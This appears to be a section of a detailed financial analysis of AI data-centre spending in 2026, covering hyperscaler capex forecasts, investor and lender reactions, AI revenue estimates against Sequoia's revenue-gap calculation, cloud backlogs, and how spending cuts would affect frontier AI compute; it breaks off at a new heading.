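The fall in Alphabet's share price in July 2026 is the best evidence that investors sometimes punish spending itself. CFO Dive reports that the shares fell by about 7% when Alphabet raised the midpoint of its spending forecast by 8%, even though Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had just grown by 82%, to $24.8 billion.

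Eight days later, Amazon's shares rose 15.3% even though it had raised its own forecast by 10%. NTB attributes the rise to much better results than the market expected, driven largely by growth in Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Analysts took this as a sign that its AI investments might be starting to pay off. Investors evidently do not always object to capex, so a company that wants a higher share price can try to report faster growth instead of spending less.

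### Microsoft's lease change in July 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for the calendar year from $190 billion to about $175 billion, and its shares rose by 15.5% the next day. But its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the results call that apart from an accounting change the company's investment plans for the year "remain unchanged" (Microsoft, 2026), so shareholders do not appear to have been rewarding a cut in spending.

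Microsoft rents some of its data centres. It counts finance leases as capex, but does not count operating leases. Accountants treat a finance lease much like buying an asset with borrowed money, and an operating lease more like ordinary rent. Under American accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of several tests, such as covering most of the building's remaining useful life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%.

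From July, Microsoft assumed that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. A lease of a given length therefore covers a smaller share of a building's life, so more new leases count as operating leases.

As an illustration, suppose Microsoft rents a new data centre worth $1 billion for 15 years, at $85 million a year. At an interest rate of 6%, the payments are worth $826 million today, or 83% of the data centre's value. That is below the 90% threshold that companies commonly use for another of the tests.

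| | Assumed life of 15 years | Assumed life of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the building's life that the lease covers | 100% | 60% |
| Type of lease | Finance | Operating |
| Capex recorded at the start | $826 million | $0 |
| Rent paid each year | $85 million | $85 million |
| Total rent over 15 years | $1.275 billion | $1.275 billion |

Microsoft gets the same building, fills it with the same chips and pays the same rent. About 18 leases of this size would remove $15 billion from the capex forecast.

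The change can make free cash flow look slightly worse. In the first year of the example, about $50 million of the rent is interest and $35 million repays the debt. Under a finance lease, the $35 million doesn't reduce free cash flow, because accountants treat it as repaying a loan. Under an operating lease, all $85 million reduces free cash flow. An investor who watched only capex would therefore think Microsoft had become more careful with money, even though free cash flow alone might suggest it had become less careful.

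Hood explained the new forecast on the call, so few professional investors can have misread it. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, told clients that the firm did not consider the change controversial, according to CFO Dive. Microsoft's other results and forecasts probably explain most of the rise in the share price. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, had grown by 43%, faster than expected, and Hood forecast growth of about 45% for the next quarter. Earnings per share had risen by 23%, excluding the effect of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Hood expected free cash flow to stay positive for the fiscal year.

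Investors may still have discouraged Microsoft from raising its spending plans. Hood said that customers wanted more computing power than the company could supply, which would normally be a reason to invest more. Microsoft kept its plans unchanged, a week after Alphabet's shares had fallen because it raised its own. Romanoff thought Microsoft had managed to "thread the needle", because investors worry about returns if a company spends too much and about its competitive position if it spends too little. But Microsoft also had trouble getting enough equipment, so it may have kept its plans unchanged because it could not have spent much more by December.

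### Microsoft's smaller forecast in October

On 28 October Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 capital spending again, to about $170 billion. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some contracts for computing power from outside suppliers had been delayed to the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expected its capital spending to grow faster once that capacity arrived.

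The quarterly figures support this explanation. In July Hood had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the quarter to September. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, according to Thoelcke's *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI* (2026), and Hood expected more than $50 billion in the following quarter. The forecast for the year therefore fell by roughly as much as Microsoft had underspent in that one quarter. Spending delayed from November 2026 to March 2027 would count toward the 2027 total instead of the 2026 total.

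A year earlier Microsoft had spent more than it forecast, $34.9 billion instead of $30 billion in the quarter to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), which quotes Hood as saying, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Even after Microsoft cut its annual forecast twice, it was still spending 30% more per quarter than in that 2025 quarter, although its spending figures no longer included some new leases.

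Some commentators nonetheless thought investors had rewarded companies for limiting their spending. The television host Jim Cramer said that Microsoft was the only hyperscaler to reduce its capex plans and that its shares "went down the least". Microsoft's shares fell by 4.7% over the week to 3 November, according to Thoelcke, while Alphabet's fell by 12.1%. But Amazon's rose by 8.5% that week, even though it had not reduced its capex forecast.

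### The October 2026 sell-off

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to spend up to a combined $828 billion on capex in 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated after their October results. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. The total would have been roughly $843 billion if Microsoft had not changed its accounting. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites.

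Of the five companies, all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. On Friday 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the fall to this spending.

Several other things went wrong in the same two days. AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) reports that Intel fell by 28.6%, its worst drop since 1974, after it forecast lower profits than analysts expected and described pressure on the personal-computer industry. Investors also worried that high interest rates might slow the construction of data centres. Alphabet had fallen by more than 12% the day before, its worst day on record, after reporting that it had burned through more cash than in the spring. Kitson's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet's search advertising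 had also weakened, and that investors feared this was partly because AI-assisted search was better at avoiding advertisements. If AI damages the business that pays for Alphabet's data centres, shareholders have a reason to sell that has little to do with the size of its capex budget.

Reports of Amazon's fall differ because they measured it at different times. The shares were down 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, when D'Innocenzio reported the results. The next day they fell as low as $229.36 but last traded at $240.35, according to Jones's *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Stock Price Breaks Below 200 Day Moving Average* (2026), and AP put the day's fall at 1.4%. Those last two figures imply a price of about $244 before the results. By Monday 2 November the shares had reached $250.80 during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *亚马逊股价上涨4.4%，报250.795美元/股，总市值报2.71万亿美元* (2026). Anyone who saw only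 the first headline would have thought that shareholders had reacted very badly to the results, but the price recovered within two trading days.

Amazon gave investors no sign that it would restrain its spending. It spent $75.9 billion in the quarter, 43% more than in the previous one, and expected to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, according to 陆's *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up".

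AI shares then fell much further. On 5 November the Nasdaq composite lost 5.5% and the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%. AP blamed high borrowing costs, expensive shares and the Democrats' election victories. The companies had all published their forecasts before this drop, so they have not yet had a regular occasion to respond to it.

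Microsoft, at least, could cut spending quickly if it wanted to. Roughly two thirds of its capex in the quarter to June went on chips and other short-lived equipment. Asked in July how Microsoft would cope if the industry had built too much, Hood said that it could "just slow down" its chip purchases and change the timing of many of its buildings. But Hood was describing a response to a fall in customer demand, and did not mention the share price. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said on the same call that everyone was reading about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

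### Lenders and buyers of new shares

Investors can limit a company's spending by refusing to buy its new bonds or shares, but only if the company needs their money. Alphabet did not need it in 2025, when it had cash left over after capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, and it raised $28.7 billion by selling notes (a kind of bond) and $12.4 billion by selling stock, according to Thoelcke.

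Alphabet's capex that quarter was $51.4 billion, so its operations must have brought in about $42.3 billion. If investors had refused to supply new money and Alphabet had been unwilling to draw on its savings, it would have had to cut capex by about 18%. The same refusal would not have forced Microsoft to cut capex, because it had $18.6 billion of free cash flow. The founders' votes would not have spared Alphabet the cut, because they don't oblige investors to buy its bonds.

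In practice Alphabet was far from that position. It raised more than four times its cash shortfall, which suggests that investors were happy to finance it, at least before the fall in October. Investors can refuse to fund a company that depends on outside money, but many of them would have to refuse at once.

A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new stock. Oracle, a software company that has become a large builder of AI data centres, had free cash flow of −$5.4 billion in its latest quarter and filed to sell both shares and bonds. Its share price had fallen 39.1% since the start of the year, so it would have to issue about 64% more shares than in January to raise the same amount, and each new sale could push the price down further. Alphabet, after its 12% fall, would need to issue only about 14% more shares.

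Lenders often lose confidence before shareholders do, because they do not share in a company's success. Suppose a small company wants to borrow $100 million to fill a data centre with chips. It has an 80% chance of ending up with an asset worth $200 million and a 20% chance of one worth $30 million, for an average of $166 million. A shareholder might well accept that gamble. A lender charging 8% would receive $108 million if the project succeeded and $30 million if it failed. That averages about $92 million, less than it lent, so it would have to charge 17.5% to break even. If Microsoft borrowed the same amount for the same project, the lender would almost certainly get its $108 million either way, because Microsoft could repay it from the rest of its business.

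This helps explain why credit has tightened mainly for weaker borrowers. Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) describes lenders becoming more cautious about Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and specialist companies that rent out AI chips. Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Parekh quotes an unnamed data-centre executive who told the Financial Times, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre." Parekh still expects companies to finish the build-out, but more slowly.

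One very large bond sale can distort the total for any month, so a drop of 80% in three months may not mean a credit crisis. JPMorgan expects large AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. The bank expects another $65 billion from riskier borrowing and $25–35 billion from securitised debt, which investors buy as shares in a pool of loans or rents. Together these would equal almost 40% of the $1.4 trillion that the bank expects companies to spend on AI that year.

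At that scale, lenders would have more influence by refusing to lend than by charging more. An extra percentage point of interest on $450 billion would cost the companies $4.5 billion a year, or about 0.3% of their capex, which is too little to justify cancelling a data centre. If investors bought only half of the bonds, the companies would be $225 billion short, and many of them would have to cut spending or sell shares. According to the report, the bond market is close to its limit.

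Borrowing costs also do not necessarily rise when AI shares fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5.3% in October 2026 but fell to 4.84% by 5 November, possibly because nervous investors moved money from shares into government debt. A strong company such as Microsoft can then borrow at a lower rate, but lenders may raise the risk premium they charge a weaker company by more than yields fell.

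Any effect of tighter credit on construction would probably be delayed. Most data centres take several years to build, and companies raise the money in advance, so JPMorgan expects much of the debt sold in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028. Lenders who became more cautious in the autumn of 2026 may have had almost no effect on that year's spending but could still reduce the number of data centres that open in 2028.

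### Forecasts that spending growth will slow

Growth in AI capex may already have peaked. *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, reports that analysts on average expect hyperscalers' annual capex to grow from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly twice that in 2030, with growth slowing sharply in 2027. That averages about 19% a year. Apollo thinks slower growth leaves the build-out more vulnerable to higher financing costs or political opposition.

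The table shows other forecasts reported by 央广网, Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The forecasts cover different groups of companies, so their totals are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly spending almost flat by the start of the year |
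| TrendForce | Up 60%, to more than $1.5 trillion | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
| UBS | Up 25% | Up 6% |
| Entext | Up about 25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | – | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics | – | AI investment down about 10% |

All five forecasts for 2027 show spending increasing, but they differ widely on how much. The market research firm TrendForce recently raised its growth estimate from 50% to 60%. It expects the nine companies it follows to spend $957 billion in 2026, about $490 billion more than in 2025. Growth of 60% in 2027 would be slower than the 106% expected for 2026, but the increase in dollars would be larger, at more than $540 billion.

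Among these forecasters, only Capital Economics, a research firm, predicts that spending will fall. A 10% drop from JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion would leave $1.26 trillion, still far above the 2026 level. So even under the most pessimistic of these forecasts, the industry would build a great deal in 2028, though less than its suppliers have been counting on.

Investor doubt explains only part of the expected slowdown. The research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It blamed tighter financing, slower revenue growth at the companies developing frontier models, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity. Data centres that cannot get a power connection would be late even if investors were willing to fund them.

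Two Chinese companies have come closer than their American rivals to announcing restraint. Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres around the world, and Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028, according to 央广网. Neither is reported to have cited its share price as the reason.

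## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Companies would depend less on lenders if AI revenue covered the cost of AI data centres. David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has published the best-known estimate of the revenue required, which rose from $200 billion in 2023 to $1.5 trillion in 2026. Each figure is the revenue that one year's equipment must bring in over its working life, so the amount needed each year is much smaller at first.

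### Cahn's calculation

In September 2023 Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion a year of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models). In *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn assumed that every dollar spent on a GPU led to about another dollar of energy costs in the data centre, bringing the total to $100 billion. Cahn also assumed that the companies using the chips to sell products would earn a 50% margin, with computing taking up half of their revenue, so their customers would have to pay $200 billion. This calculation includes no profit for the cloud company that owns the data centre, so the revenue actually needed would be higher.

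Cahn then estimated how much AI revenue there might be. The press had reported $1 billion a year for OpenAI. Cahn assumed $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. That adds up to $71 billion and leaves a gap of $129 billion, which Cahn rounded to "$125B+". Most of these figures were placeholders that Cahn considered extremely generous.

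Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* repeated the calculation in June 2024, after Nvidia's sales rate had roughly tripled. The first doubling now covered buildings and backup generators as well as energy. The earlier placeholder revenue figures plus $3.4 billion for OpenAI came to about $73 billion. Cahn added a few more companies and put the gap at $500 billion.

The table shows each version in billions of dollars. Nvidia's rates after 2023 are the ones that Cahn's totals imply.

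| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's annual sales rate | 50 | 150 | 210 | 375 |
| Doubled for the rest of the data centre | 100 | 300 | 420 | 750 |
| Doubled again for profit margins | 200 | 600 | 840 | 1,500 |
| Gap after estimated AI revenue | 125 | 500 | – | – |

Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, kept both doublings but changed what they cover. The 50% margin now has to pay the cloud company as well as the company selling the AI product. Cahn also reached the same total by doubling the roughly $750 billion that hyperscalers were expected to spend on data centres in 2026. Capex excludes running costs such as electricity, so in this second calculation the margin also has to cover the power bill.

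The four years add up to a little over $3 trillion of lifetime revenue for everything built since ChatGPT's release. Cahn expects the estimate based on Nvidia's sales to become too low, because it leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves and memory has become much more expensive.

### How the answer changes with the life of a chip

Comparing the lifetime revenue needed from one year's purchases with a single year's sales makes sense only if companies spend the same amount every year. If chips last five years and each year's purchases must eventually bring in $600 billion, then after five years, five years' purchases are in use. Each must earn $120 billion a year, so the industry needs $600 billion a year. But while spending is still growing, most of the equipment is new and has years left to earn revenue.

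The next table spreads the $1.5 trillion for 2026 over different periods. The last two rows show the result if two thirds of the money goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, as it did at Microsoft in the quarter to June 2026, and the rest goes on assets that last 15 years. About a year earlier, Microsoft's split was closer to half and half, according to Directions on Microsoft.

| Assumed working life | Revenue needed each year |
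|---|---|
| One year for everything | $1,500 billion |
| Three years for everything | $500 billion |
| Five years for everything | $300 billion |
| Three years for chips, 15 for the rest | $367 billion |
| Five years for chips, 15 for the rest | $233 billion |

Spreading the cost over a five-year asset life cuts the annual figure by 80%. Not all of the margin in the $300 billion is profit. To recover $750 billion over five years and earn a 10% return, the owners would need about $198 billion a year, leaving about $102 billion of the $300 billion for electricity, staff, research and taxes.

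But each year's purchases add to the revenue the industry needs. If the equipment in all four of Cahn's totals lasts five years and starts earning the year after purchase, the industry needed about $328 billion of revenue in 2026 and will need $628 billion in 2027. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the requirement would reach almost $1.4 trillion in 2030 and the full $1.5 trillion in 2031. These sums are somewhat too high, because Cahn uses Nvidia's sales rate at the end of each year rather than the year's average.

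Other estimates are similar. Venture investor Tunguz calculates that AI revenue must exceed $1.2–1.5 trillion a year by 2030 to service the industry's debts. J.P. Morgan thinks the industry needs $650 billion in new annual revenue to earn a 10% return, according to anomalyinvestments in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*.

Whether five years is realistic depends on how fast new chips improve. In 2024 Cahn pointed out that Nvidia's coming B100 would offer 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, so each dollar would buy twice as much computing. If customers don't care whose chips they rent, the owner of an older chip must then halve its rental price. Railways, a common comparison for the AI boom, do not have this problem, because track does not become twice as good every two years and the owner of the only line between two cities can charge a high price.

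So far a shortage of computing power has protected the owners of older chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all said in October 2026 that they could not add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Old chips would lose value much faster if demand weakened just as a better generation arrived. Some lenders seem to want protection against this. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $35 billion for Anthropic's computing, in which the chip supplier Broadcom would support the residual value behind the safest notes.

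### Which revenue to count

Estimates of AI revenue in 2025 ranged from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion, according to Dubach. The run rates disclosed by AI vendors totalled $100–135 billion. The research firm IDC counted $307 billion of spending on AI solutions, while Gartner's figure, the highest, covered all AI spending worldwide. Cahn's test requires a figure that excludes spending on data centres, because otherwise that spending would be counted as part of the revenue meant to repay it.

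Gains to advertising and search are harder to classify. Meta sells very little AI directly, but AI helps it choose which advertisements to show. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $53 billion at an annual rate. If AI caused a quarter of that growth, it brought Meta about $13 billion a year, more than the $10 billion that Cahn allowed in 2023. Nobody outside Meta can check the true share. AI may also reduce some advertising revenue, as investors feared at Google in October. A fair total would include both the gains and the losses, which Cahn's placeholders do only roughly.

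Adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue counts some spending twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $60 to run the model, the two companies together report $160 in revenue, but the customer has spent only $100 on AI.

A similar problem affects comparisons of OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. In the autumn of 2026 investors adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to make the two comparable, and a rate of about $70 billion a year began to circulate. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's own figure was nearer $50 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. Other things may have moved the shares too, but if the report was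 the cause, investors sold largely because the two figures counted revenue differently.

### What developers and cloud companies earn

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage charges by 13 (Evans, 2026) and one month of subscriptions by 12. A growing company's run rate is higher than its past year's revenue, and future revenue could fall short of it if customers reduce their usage. The figures below come from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

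| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $81 billion (31 October) | About $50 billion (end of September) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

The two run rates total about $131 billion, or 40% of the $328 billion that the five-year calculation requires for 2026. Other companies also sell AI, and Tunguz put the annual total for cloud companies and model developers at $100–200 billion, which would be 30% to 61% of the requirement.

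If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, they would need about a year to reach the 2027 requirement of $628 billion by themselves. At 20% a quarter, they would need more than two years, and the requirement would have risen again by then. Anthropic's growth has already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and the company warns in its share prospectus that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

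Anthropic is close to covering its costs, but OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its loss at $21 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts the loss at about $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts. The $21 billion loss matches revenue minus $34 billion of spending, so the other $17.5 billion or so probably comes from items outside normal operations.

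Cloud businesses are growing quickly and profitably. In the third quarter of 2026 Azure's revenue grew by 48% from a year earlier, Google Cloud's by 103% and Amazon Web Services' by 39%, all faster than in the previous quarter. Google Cloud kept 36% of its revenue as operating profit, up from 24%, though its revenue also includes office software and sales of its own chips.

Those margins will be harder to maintain because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, and companies have so far deducted little of the cost of most new ones from profit. Each $100 billion of equipment reduces profit by $20 billion a year if a company assumes it will last five years, or by $16.7 billion if it assumes six.

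### Contracts from developers that lose money

Cloud companies answer doubts about demand by pointing to their backlog. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) defines backlog as a company's own total of future revenue under committed contracts. The customer has usually not paid yet. CoreWeave's backlog was about $132 billion at the end of September 2026, and only $10 billion of it was deferred revenue, meaning work billed but not yet done.

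The four largest backlogs total almost $2.5 trillion, and a few contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic make up a large share. The table combines Sean's figures with those in Moadel's *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (2026) and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of signed computing contracts. Anthropic's minimum commitments come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

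| Cloud company | Backlog | From OpenAI | From Anthropic | Share from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 250 | 45 | 44% |
| Oracle | 664 | 300 | – | 45% |
| Amazon | 578 | 138 | 110 | 43% |
| Google | 561 | Unknown | 121 | At least 22% |
| Total | 2,480 | 688 | 276 | 39% |

The shares are approximate because OpenAI has probably used some of its $250 billion Azure commitment since signing it in October 2025, and the contracts may include optional amounts that cloud companies leave out of their backlogs. The $138 billion is the amount left after subtracting Anthropic's minimum from Amazon's contracts with the two developers. Even so, unprofitable customers probably account for more than a third of these backlogs.

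Most of that share comes from OpenAI, whose loss last quarter exceeded its revenue. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is especially clear from its backlog, which was $392 billion in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), just before OpenAI made its $250 billion Azure commitment. The backlog has since grown by $285 billion.

Anthropic's commitments are firmer than OpenAI's. AIStockWire classifies about $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including deals under which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can still leave some of these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

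Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, including leases. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, equal to 87% of its October revenue run rate. Payments then average about $117 billion a year over the next three and a quarter years, so Anthropic has to keep growing just to pay for computing power.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some suppliers have invested in the developers that buy from them. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, according to Parameter. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar deal from November 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure.

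Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the supplier's computing power. The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and, if the computing cost $6 billion to provide, $4 billion of profit. No outside customer has paid anything, and the supplier has spent a net $6 billion in cash for a stake in the developer. The deal pays off only if that stake is really worth more than $6 billion, which depends on customers paying the developer later.

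Deals like this can make demand look stronger than it is, but they account for only a small part of that demand. The $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia, plus the roughly $11 billion of stock that Google and Broadcom bought in November 2026, equals less than 3% of Anthropic's commitments. Other investments by suppliers would raise that percentage. Cahn's test avoids the problem because it measures what final customers pay.

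Circular deals may do more damage when prices fall. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia have counted paper gains on their AI investments as profit, and that they would have to record losses if OpenAI sold shares at a lower valuation. A supplier with a 10% stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $20 billion on paper if that value fell by a fifth. The supplier might also lose orders from the developer, which would give its shareholders another reason to sell.

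### How long the doubt could last

Doubts about AI revenue have lasted three years without stopping the spending. *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs had been asking for two years when AI would produce profits. Cahn wrote in 2024 that the bubble was "reaching a tipping point", and the sum in question has since risen by 150%. He expected overbuilding to hurt investors but give start-ups cheap computing power, and he never wanted companies to stop developing AI.

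Better models have also weakened doubts that AI revenue can repay the spending. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) put AI revenue at only tens of billions of dollars a year and expected AGI to slip into the 2030s. Seven months later, after the use of coding agents had grown rapidly, he wrote that everyone should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. He still thinks the industry needs another advance like coding agents to justify its spending.

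Financial doubt is unreliable support for a safety pause because the advances that bring in revenue, such as agents that can work for hours without help, are often the ones that alarm people who want a pause. Such advances would probably restore investors' confidence while strengthening the safety argument for a pause.

Investors can also doubt one AI developer more than another. In early December OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, only weeks after Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion at $1.5 trillion. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". If money moves from the weaker developer to the stronger one, total spending may continue at much the same rate.

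A longer period of doubt is most likely if OpenAI cannot pay for what it has ordered. In July it expected to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, so it will depend on outside money for years. If it defaulted or renegotiated, up to 28% of the four largest backlogs would be in question, and lenders might refuse to finance other developers until they had seen several years of profit. That could hold back construction for longer than the dip at Meta in 2023 lasted. But construction would still pick up again when customers started paying enough, whether or not anyone had made the models safer.

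## Whether less spending would slow frontier AI

If lenders refused to finance OpenAI's orders, fewer data centres would open, but its models could keep improving for some time. A spending cut has to affect chip orders, deliveries and construction before a developer has less computing power than it planned. Even then, the developer can serve fewer customers instead of cutting research. If spending on chips stopped growing but did not fall, a given advance in AI would, on current estimates, be delayed by anything from less than a month to almost two years. Much of that range exists because it is unclear whether better algorithms depend on having more chips.

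### From a cancelled order to a weaker model

A lower capex forecast does not always mean fewer chips. Microsoft lowered its forecast in July 2026 by reclassifying leases, which removed nothing from its data centres. When a company does cut spending, how soon that has an effect depends on what it cancels. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates how long each kind of project takes. The table combines those estimates with a newer one for the largest sites from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

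| What the company cancels | Time until the loss is felt |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| An order for chips | About 6 months |
| An ordinary data centre | 1–2 years |
| A gigawatt-scale data centre | About 2 years |
| An upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Chips also take time to install. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, but only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million was probably running. Even if every company had stopped ordering chips on 1 January 2026, the equivalent of another 4 to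 8 million H100s would have come into use over the next six months.

Developers then need weeks or months to train a model and more time to test it. If a company cancelled a chip order in January, the effect might not appear in its released models until the following year.

Chip suppliers also make commitments well in advance. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is about five times its reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If one customer cancelled, Nvidia would have a strong reason to offer the chips to another, at a discount if necessary.

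Long lead times could slow AI even without a crash. Epoch AI expected investors to pay for growth in steps of about tenfold and to check the returns on each step before funding the next. Each step takes about a year longer than the one before, so investors wait longer to see the returns. Epoch AI therefore expected a developer to have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as a simple trend would suggest.

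The forecast assumed OpenAI's computing power, measured in dollars, would grow about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget. Investors have not yet been as cautious as the forecast assumed they would be.

### Why the stock of chips keeps growing

A company that buys fewer chips this year still has the ones it bought before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, while performance per dollar is growing by a factor of 1.49. Spending on chips must therefore be rising by about 68% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68).

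If sales have grown steadily at that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. The table starts with 100 units of installed computing power and shows four spending paths. It assumes that no chips wear out and that performance per dollar keeps improving at the same rate.

| Annual spending on chips | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
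| Keeps growing by 68% a year | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Stays flat | 100 | 189 | 323 | 521 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 100 | 145 | 211 | 311 |
| Falls by 80%, then stays flat | 100 | 118 | 145 | 184 |

Even if companies cut spending by 80%, they would still have 18% more computing power a year later. Yet even flat spending would leave the industry with 24% less computing power than planned after one year and 67% less after three. Chip prices would probably fall if many customers cut spending at once, so these figures somewhat overstate the loss.

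Frontier developers would not have to bear their full share of a cut in AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Including the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, weaker language models, image generators and other kinds of AI. A frontier developer with enough money could outbid many of the other users for chips.

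If worldwide AI spending stayed flat, OpenAI and Anthropic might keep expanding their computing power at the same pace through the first year, but probably not through the second. Suppose they together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. They would then need 42% of the total after one year and 99% after two. Google, Meta and their advertisers would be unlikely to give up nearly all the computing power they use.

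### Moving chips from customers to training

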